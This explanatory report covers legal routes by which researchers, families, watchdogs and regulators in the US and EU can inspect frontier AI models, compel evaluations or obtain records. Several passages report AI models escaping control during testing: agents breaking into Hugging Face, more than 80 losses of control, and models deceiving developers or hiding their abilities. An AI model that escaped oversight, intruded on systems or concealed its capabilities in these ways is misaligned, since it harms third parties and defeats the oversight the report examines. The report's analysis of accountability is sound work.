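# Whether researchers and affected people can inspect AI models, compel evaluations or obtain records

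## What would a right to inspect, test or challenge an AI model consist of?

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power the leading chatbots and coding assistants. Lawyers and policy writers call these companies frontier developers, though each law defines the category differently. In California, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. An outsider is anyone other than the developer or a public authority, such as an academic who studies the models, a user who says a model caused harm, or a group that checks whether developers keep their promises.

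*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described the way companies build, test and safeguard their AI systems as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers, who live with outcomes they "have little ability to scrutinize or contest". It noted that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. They can also influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. This access depends on the developer's permission, whereas a right of access would hold even if the developer refused.

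### Four requests and three claimants

People who ask for "access" to an AI model may want different things. Some want to inspect its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), what happens inside it as it produces an answer, or the filters around it. Some want an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. They might run the test themselves or have someone else do it. Others want records, such as test results, incident reports, logs of conversations or documents about the training data. And some want to challenge a conclusion the developer has reached, for instance that a model was safe to release.

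Whether someone can inspect a system or only read its records can decide a case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of the source code of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence in criminal cases. The audit found that the program was written to leave out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA, which made guilt look likelier than it was. Nobody could have seen this from the published method or the documentation, and the code could be audited only because a court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

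Yet Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. An outsider with little access to the model may still learn a lot with detailed documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests. If the documentation is hard to get, the model, data and logs may support many of the same inferences. This argument is persuasive for inspection, evaluation and records, which are all ways of finding something out. It does not apply to a challenge, because proving that a test was weak does not by itself change the decision to release the model.

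An academic might doubt a developer's statement that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, suspecting that the tests behind it were too easy. The academic would want an evaluation or, failing that, the developer's own records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades what a company might disclose about its internal tests. The least detailed grade is a bare assertion, which is no use to someone who already doubts the company's word. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, an evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller disclosure would add the method, sample size and confidence intervals, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model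 misbehave.

The second claimant is a family that blames a chatbot for a relative's death. MLex (2025) reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 after the deaths of several young people who had used its chatbot. The family mostly wants records: the conversations, reports of similar incidents, and any tests of how the model responds to people in distress. It may also want an expert to test the version the relative used, but the company may have updated or retired that version by then. Cen and colleagues raise this problem about AI evidence generally.

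The third is a watchdog group that compares a developer's safety framework with its conduct in releasing a model and concludes that the developer broke its own rules. The group wants to challenge the release and may need records to do it.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of these disputes centre on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what precautions to take when it has. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report published with a particular model that covers the developer's tests, their results and the safeguards.

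California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework and, for each new model, the kind of information that goes into a system card. Committee staff at the California State Assembly described the act as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as Public.law prints it, the framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of third-party assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company must then comply with its framework.

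At or before each release, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may do this in a system card. The academic would want the full assessments, but the public gets only summaries. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

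The frameworks that SB 53 requires deal only with catastrophic risk. The statutory definition, which CounselStack reproduces, covers a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. One person's death after months of conversation with a chatbot falls well outside that definition, so the family could read the developer's whole framework and find little that bears on its case.

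In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. In the group's reading, that triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently for extended periods), which it believed the model lacked.

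The dispute involves two questions. The first is what the framework requires, which anyone can argue about from the published text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The second is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, and has said it has no definitive way to measure this property. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To settle the second question, someone would have to examine the proxy tests or run better ones, so the challenge depends on records and evaluation as well as the published text.

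### How far into a model an outsider can see

Charnock and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its output but cannot examine its internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's weights and internal activity and alter them to see what changes. White-box access does not require giving the evaluator a copy of the model, since the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator work through an interface or on the company's premises.

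Ordinary customers have limited black-box access, in which they can query the finished product with its safety filters on and a cap on the number of questions. This is a serious handicap for academics. If the model refuses a question about pathogens, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. An evaluator with better black-box access can find out by querying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Deeper access gives better evidence still, but it also gives the developer a more legitimate reason to deny access. For example, outsiders who see the model's probabilities can use them to work out details of its size and design.

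### Standing, a right of action and a remedy

If a developer refuses a claimant's request, the next step in the United States would be a lawsuit, where the claimant would face three separate hurdles. Standing requires a person to have a sufficient stake, usually a concrete injury, before a court will hear the case. A private right of action allows private persons, not only officials, to sue over a breach of the law that grants it. The remedy is what the court can order if the claimant wins, and for these claimants it would have to include access.

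In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court gave the hypothetical example of a Maine factory that breaks a federal environmental law and pollutes a neighbour's land. In the example, Congress has allowed both the neighbour and a resident of Hawaii to sue. The neighbour's case can proceed because the pollution damaged her property. A federal court would dismiss the Hawaii resident's case for lack of standing, because that person has suffered no harm.

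The Court's example can be extended. If Congress had left enforcement solely to a government agency, the neighbour would still be injured but could not sue under that law. If Congress had let her sue only for money, she could win without ever seeing the factory's emissions records or having an expert inspect the site. She might see some of the records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which a court can make each side hand over evidence. But discovery is meant to help her prove her claim, and it ends if the parties settle.

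The U.S. Supreme Court had already separated these questions in *Davis v. Passman* (1979), where it observed that a plaintiff may have a right of action and still be "entitled to no relief at all". It also pointed to a law that Congress had passed to protect investors, under which only the Securities and Exchange Commission, and not the investors, could go to court to make the body responsible for protecting them do its job.

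Of the three claimants, the family gets furthest, because a death is plainly an injury and ordinary tort law gives the family a right to sue. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint in the San Francisco courts, relies on claims such as defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and a bereaved family can make much the same claims. However, such claims usually lead to money, and records come only through discovery, if at all. Cen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in discovery, in which claimants cannot show why they need the evidence without first seeing some of it, and the company need not hand it over until they have shown why.

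The watchdog group has no right of action against a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (also on Public.law), the case must be "brought only by the Attorney General". The group might establish standing more easily in California, where state courts do not follow the federal rules, according to a commentary on JD Supra, but it would still need a right of action. SB 53 does include a private right of action, but gives it to whistleblowers inside the companies who suffer retaliation, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

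The academic is worst placed. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but here too only the attorney general can seek the penalty. An academic who went to federal court because they doubted a safety claim would probably be in the same position as the Hawaiian. Even if the state won a penalty, that would not let the academic query the model.

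Legislators can clear all three hurdles with one statute. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone whose request for a federal agency's records is denied may sue to obtain them. Chemerinsky (2023) explains in *What's Standing After TransUnion* that courts have always treated the denial itself as a sufficient injury, although no right to the documents existed until Congress created one. The Act does not cover frontier AI developers, because they are private companies.

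Public officials have powers that the academic, the family and the watchdog group lack. When the Florida Attorney General's office sued OpenAI in 2026, it said it was acting "in the public interest", whereas a private plaintiff in federal court would have had to point to an injury. Some authorities can also demand documents from frontier developers, and the European Commission can test their models.

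## What can public authorities demand from frontier developers?

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with further duties for the most advanced models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of that risk. These go beyond California's definition of catastrophic risk but still concern large-scale harm, so the death of one chatbot user would not obviously qualify.

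The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require access to their models, but before then it depended on their cooperation. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but the AI Office could not have required Anthropic to give it access too.

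### Documents first, then the model

The European Commission will usually start by requesting documents. Under *Article 91*, as published by the Commission, it may ask for the records the Act already requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

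The Commission may also send a request on behalf of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. This is the closest academics come to a power of inquiry under this part of the Act, but only the panel as a body can use it, not individual members or outside academics.

*Article 92*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, also lets the AI Office test a model in two situations. The first is when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, and here the AI Office need not have asked for documents first. In both situations, it must first consult the board of member-state representatives that advises on the Act. Before asking for access to the model, it may also hold a "structured dialogue"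 with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that lets software send questions to a model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would reveal little about what a model can do, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

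Under the regulation, the Commission must issue a decision that specifies which components the developer has to open, how and by when. These may include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also get white-box access, which lets them inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. This can extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation does not mention "helpful-only" versions, but the Commission could apparently demand one if the company's staff can use it.

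Several of the practical rules are meant to prevent a developer from formally complying while still obstructing the test. The decision can set minimum speeds and volumes, because a systematic evaluation may need a very large number of queries. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the work. The Commission can also make it switch off logging where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it, since the company could otherwise see which questions the evaluators asked and prepare its next model for them.

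The Commission's access is limited to what is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It could hardly justify demanding a chatbot's weights to check whether the chatbot discloses that it is an AI, but it might if it suspected that a model was hiding its abilities.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf. Normally it must publish a call for applicants with selection criteria. It can use the call to build a standing list and later appoint people from that list without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

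The Commission may struggle to find independent experts. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because outside evaluators have mostly gained their experience of unreleased models through them. Joel Christoph, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, pointed out the shortage of qualified evaluators in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

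A developer can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Experts must keep what they learn secure and confidential. An academic appointed as an expert could therefore examine a model's weights for the Commission and find that the developer's tests were too easy, but have no right to publish the evidence. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish it either.

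### Corrective measures, fines and the developer's defences

If the European Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* lets it ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies settle an investigation without a formal finding against them.

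Article 93 uses the word "request", but developers can be fined for refusing. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a requested measure, withholds information or denies access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the article sets no such limit. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

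The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

Developers have substantial protections against all this:

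- Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes.
- The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not pass its contents to the company.
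- The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. An information request or a demand for model access restarts the clock, though normally not beyond ten years in total.
- The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or reduce the fine. It can also increase it.

These rights belong to the accused company. Neither the family of someone who died after using a chatbot nor a watchdog group can see the Commission's file on the developer, even if the case concerns the model they are worried about. Complaints to the AI Office follow separate rules.

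### The first four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Article 91 obliges model developers to answer, although each request was titled "Simple request for information", which in EU practice can suggest that a reply is optional. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that companies need not answer "simple" requests about AI systems, the finished products built on models.

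The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Another went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If those companies comply, the public will be able to read the summaries, because the Act requires their publication. Companies have no similar duty to publish their answers about security and testing.

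At first the Commission did not name the recipients. In October its digital policy commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. In OpenAI's case, two models had generated more than 700 autonomous agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

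On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many such incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which cases had affected Europe. Developers already have to report serious incidents to the office. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's remarks that they had done so, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This last problem limits any power to demand records, since a company cannot hand over a record of something it failed to notice.

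On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". It had therefore not yet used its power to demand access to either company's models for evaluation.

The proceedings may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad reading that could lead to the first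 court disputes over the Act. The official's view makes practical sense, since Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not the models were on sale. But it would also mean that the Commission gains authority over an unreleased model only after its containment has failed.

Staffing is another constraint. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small Commission team can request documents from 30 companies, but testing even a few of their models in depth would take many more specialists.

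### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, but as of December 2026 only California's, SB 53, is in force. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and summaries. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

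All frontier developers, including those with lower revenues, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, so theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. From what is publicly known, the break-in at Hugging Face seems to qualify only if it meets that last test. EU officials, by contrast, could write to OpenAI and ask about it.

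The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports but has no power under SB 53 to test a model. It must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them. The state's public-records law does not apply to these summaries or to the developers' incident reports. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

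An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, made developers publish their assessments of internal models and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators removed the audits, made the assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation. In the EU, a company with annual revenue of $500 million, roughly the threshold for California's stricter duties, could face a fine of up to €15 million.

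New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendments, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), in March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the law into line with California's, but several differences remain. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

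New York's original bill let the state's attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Under the final law, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its running costs, as BillTrack50 notes. The department can also write further rules, which could matter more than the shorter deadline because the state could ask developers for more without passing another law. California legislators, by contrast, dropped a plan to let the attorney general change by regulation which companies their law covers.

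Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The agency will also receive regular summaries of risks from internal use. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with the same penalties as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

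Illinois's main addition is an independent audit, which California dropped. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the Act, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits could help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but would help much less if a developer's framework was weak. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, whereas in the EU the Commission appoints the experts.

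### Where testing depends on consent

The US federal government has no equivalent of the Commission's power to demand access to a model. Around 1 August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and a lawsuit over the framework's text is under way. The government's main contact with developers on testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to new models before and after release.

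CAISI used to publish some of its findings, such as a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it has since halted its public reports. Voluntary testing can still help officials, and it may help developers fix problems before release. But academics can no longer count on having an independent government assessment to compare with a company's claims.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models only if their developers agree. In November 2024 it published results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had tested before release with its American counterpart. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model, and the institute could not order the company to hand it over or seek a fine for the refusal. If the European Commission had formally demanded access to the same model under Article 92, it could have fined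 Anthropic up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing.

The table sets out the position as of December 2026.

| Authority | Power | Compulsory or voluntary | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office) | Demand documents and access to models, including weights; request or order measures; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Compulsory | Training-data summaries that developers publish, and whatever the Commission announces |
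| California (Office of Emergency Services and attorney general) | Receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks; seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Compulsory | Developers' frameworks and release summaries; confidential reports stay with the state |
| New York (Department of Financial Services), from 2027 | Receive reports and disclosure statements; write rules; enforce penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Compulsory | Transparency reports that developers publish before release |
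| Illinois (emergency management agency and attorney general), from 2027 | Receive incident reports and risk summaries; yearly outside audits from 2028; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Compulsory | Developers' safety frameworks |
| US federal government (CAISI) | Review and test models that developers submit | Voluntary | No new reports since CAISI halted publication |
| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | Test models that developers submit | Voluntary | Results that the institute publishes |

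## Can an outsider make a regulator investigate?

Anyone can ask a public authority to investigate a frontier developer, but hardly anyone can force it to. In the United States, the authority can usually ignore the request, and courts rarely intervene. The EU's AI Act gives people a formal right to complain, though they may never receive a decision. EU data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, because they can challenge a data protection authority's answer in court.

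### The Midas Project and California's attorney general

The Midas Project made its accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex within days of the model's release in February 2026. OpenAI responded that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguously worded and that the disputed safeguards did not apply to a model without long-range autonomy. Nolan reported that OpenAI had tried to clear up the ambiguity in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before the release.

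The group has a good point. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have written the condition about autonomy into the framework. Rules don't constrain a company much if it can reinterpret them in its report on the model they cover.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not since announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

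SB 53 gives the public one formal way to alert the state, which is to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. A missing safeguard is not in itself an incident, so this route would not have helped the Midas Project.

In September the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The new allegations concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to satisfy SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for its next three major releases, including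 GPT-6 Astra, gave none of these tiers. Instead, OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements. This dispute is much easier for an outsider to judge than the one in February, because anyone can read the system cards and see that the tiers are missing, without testing a model or trusting the company's experts. But a stronger case does not give the group any more power to make the state act.

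California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did investigate OpenAI that autumn, but over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He announced the formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a binding demand for information, around the end of that month. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and mentions neither SB 53 nor the Midas Project.

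California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Midas Project had been making a similar claim since February.

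California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the incidents and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

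Even the attorney general has struggled to get records. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The complaint also made public OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. Outsiders can therefore contribute evidence, but they have no say in how the state uses it.

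A family that blames a chatbot for a relative's death might find officials more receptive. The Associated Press counted at least eight states already suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, including claims that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves. But the family cannot direct those cases and has no automatic right to the evidence the states collect.

OpenAI, by contrast, has been able to demand records from its critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of Encode, although neither organisation was a party to the case. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors.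 Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. OpenAI could use subpoenas because it was already in a lawsuit, whereas the Midas Project had no lawsuit in which to demand OpenAI's records.

### If the attorney general does nothing

The main American precedent on official inaction is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. Prisoners whom Texas and Oklahoma had sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to intervene, arguing that it had never approved the drugs for executions, and the agency had refused.

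The Court reasoned that an agency is better placed than a judge to decide whether a breach occurred, whether the agency would win, whether the case fits its priorities and whether it has the money. It added that when an agency declines to act, it does not use its coercive power against anyone, so a court has less to protect people from. It also compared the decision not to act to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges, which courts have long left to prosecutors.

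An outsider can overcome the presumption if Congress has told the agency when it must act. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a defeated candidate in a union election wanted the Secretary of Labor to challenge the result. The law said the secretary "shall" sue if he found probable cause of a violation, and the Supreme Court allowed a limited review of his reasons for refusing. *Heckler* also left open whether courts could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. A watchdog group that complained to the Federal Trade Commission about a misleading safety claim would have trouble using either exception, because the commission can choose its cases and a single refusal is not a policy.

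Standing is another obstacle. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to sue to make the federal government arrest more people under immigration law, even though the states had measurable costs. An academic who is worried about a model is therefore very unlikely to have standing to demand enforcement against others.

*Heckler* applies to federal agencies, not California's attorney general, though the result under state law is likely to be the same. A California court can use a writ of mandate to order an official to carry out a clear duty, but it normally cannot dictate how the official uses a discretionary power. SB 53 allows but does not require the attorney general to seek penalties.

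If California never acts on the Midas Project's allegations, the group could take them to a district attorney or the city attorney of a large city, who can also sue under the unfair competition law. OpenAI would probably object that SB 53 reserves its penalties for cases brought by the attorney general, and no court has settled the point. The group could also lobby legislators to require an answer to complaints, or keep publishing its findings, as it did in September. Publishing seems the most realistic option and can embarrass a company, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to hand over any records.

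### Who can complain under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act creates four ways for someone other than the European Commission to start an inquiry. They differ in who can use them and in how much the authority must do in response.

| Provision | Who can use it | What it covers | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the Act | Take the complaint into account |
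| Article 89 | Companies and others that build AI systems on a model | Suspected breaches by the model's developer | Receive the complaint; the Act does not require an investigation |
| Article 90 | The scientific panel | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the criteria for systemic risk | Consider the alert; the Commission may then use its powers |
| Article 77 | National bodies that protect fundamental rights | High-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment | Provide documents and, if they are insufficient, organise a test on request |

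Article 85 of the EU AI Act is the most open complaint route. A complainant needs only grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, and does not have to show an injury or live in the EU, so The Midas Project could use it. The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate or rule on it.

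Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including frontier models. If an academic complained to a national authority that a developer had tested its model too leniently for biological risks, the authority could at most ask the Commission to use its powers.

Article 89 covers models but gives the right to complain only to a "downstream provider", someone who offers an AI system with the model built into it. For example, a hospital software company that uses a frontier model could complain that the developer had withheld technical information the developer owed it. The complaint must set out the facts, the rules at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach.

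A watchdog group might try to gain the right to complain to the AI Office by releasing its own tool built on the model, since the Act counts systems offered free of charge. Nobody appears to have tried this, and even if it worked, the group would not have a right to an investigation. An academic's private test system probably would not qualify, because the Act excludes systems made solely for scientific research.

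Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". An alert has more weight than an ordinary complaint because it lets the Commission demand access to a model without first asking for documents. An academic could send evidence to panel members, but the panel does not have to respond, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

Article 77 is the only one of the four that can lead to a compulsory test. It covers bodies such as equality commissions and data protection authorities. Suppose a job applicant suspects that a recruitment tool built on a frontier model rejects people of her ethnic background. She can complain to the equality body, which can obtain the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, the body can ask the market surveillance authority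 to organise a test, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time. The applicant cannot demand any of this, and the test would examine the recruitment tool, not the underlying model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, postponing the duties on most high-risk uses, including recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. This weakens Article 77 for now, because equality bodies can obtain only documents that the Act already requires someone to produce. The Commission's original proposal would also have made these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company.

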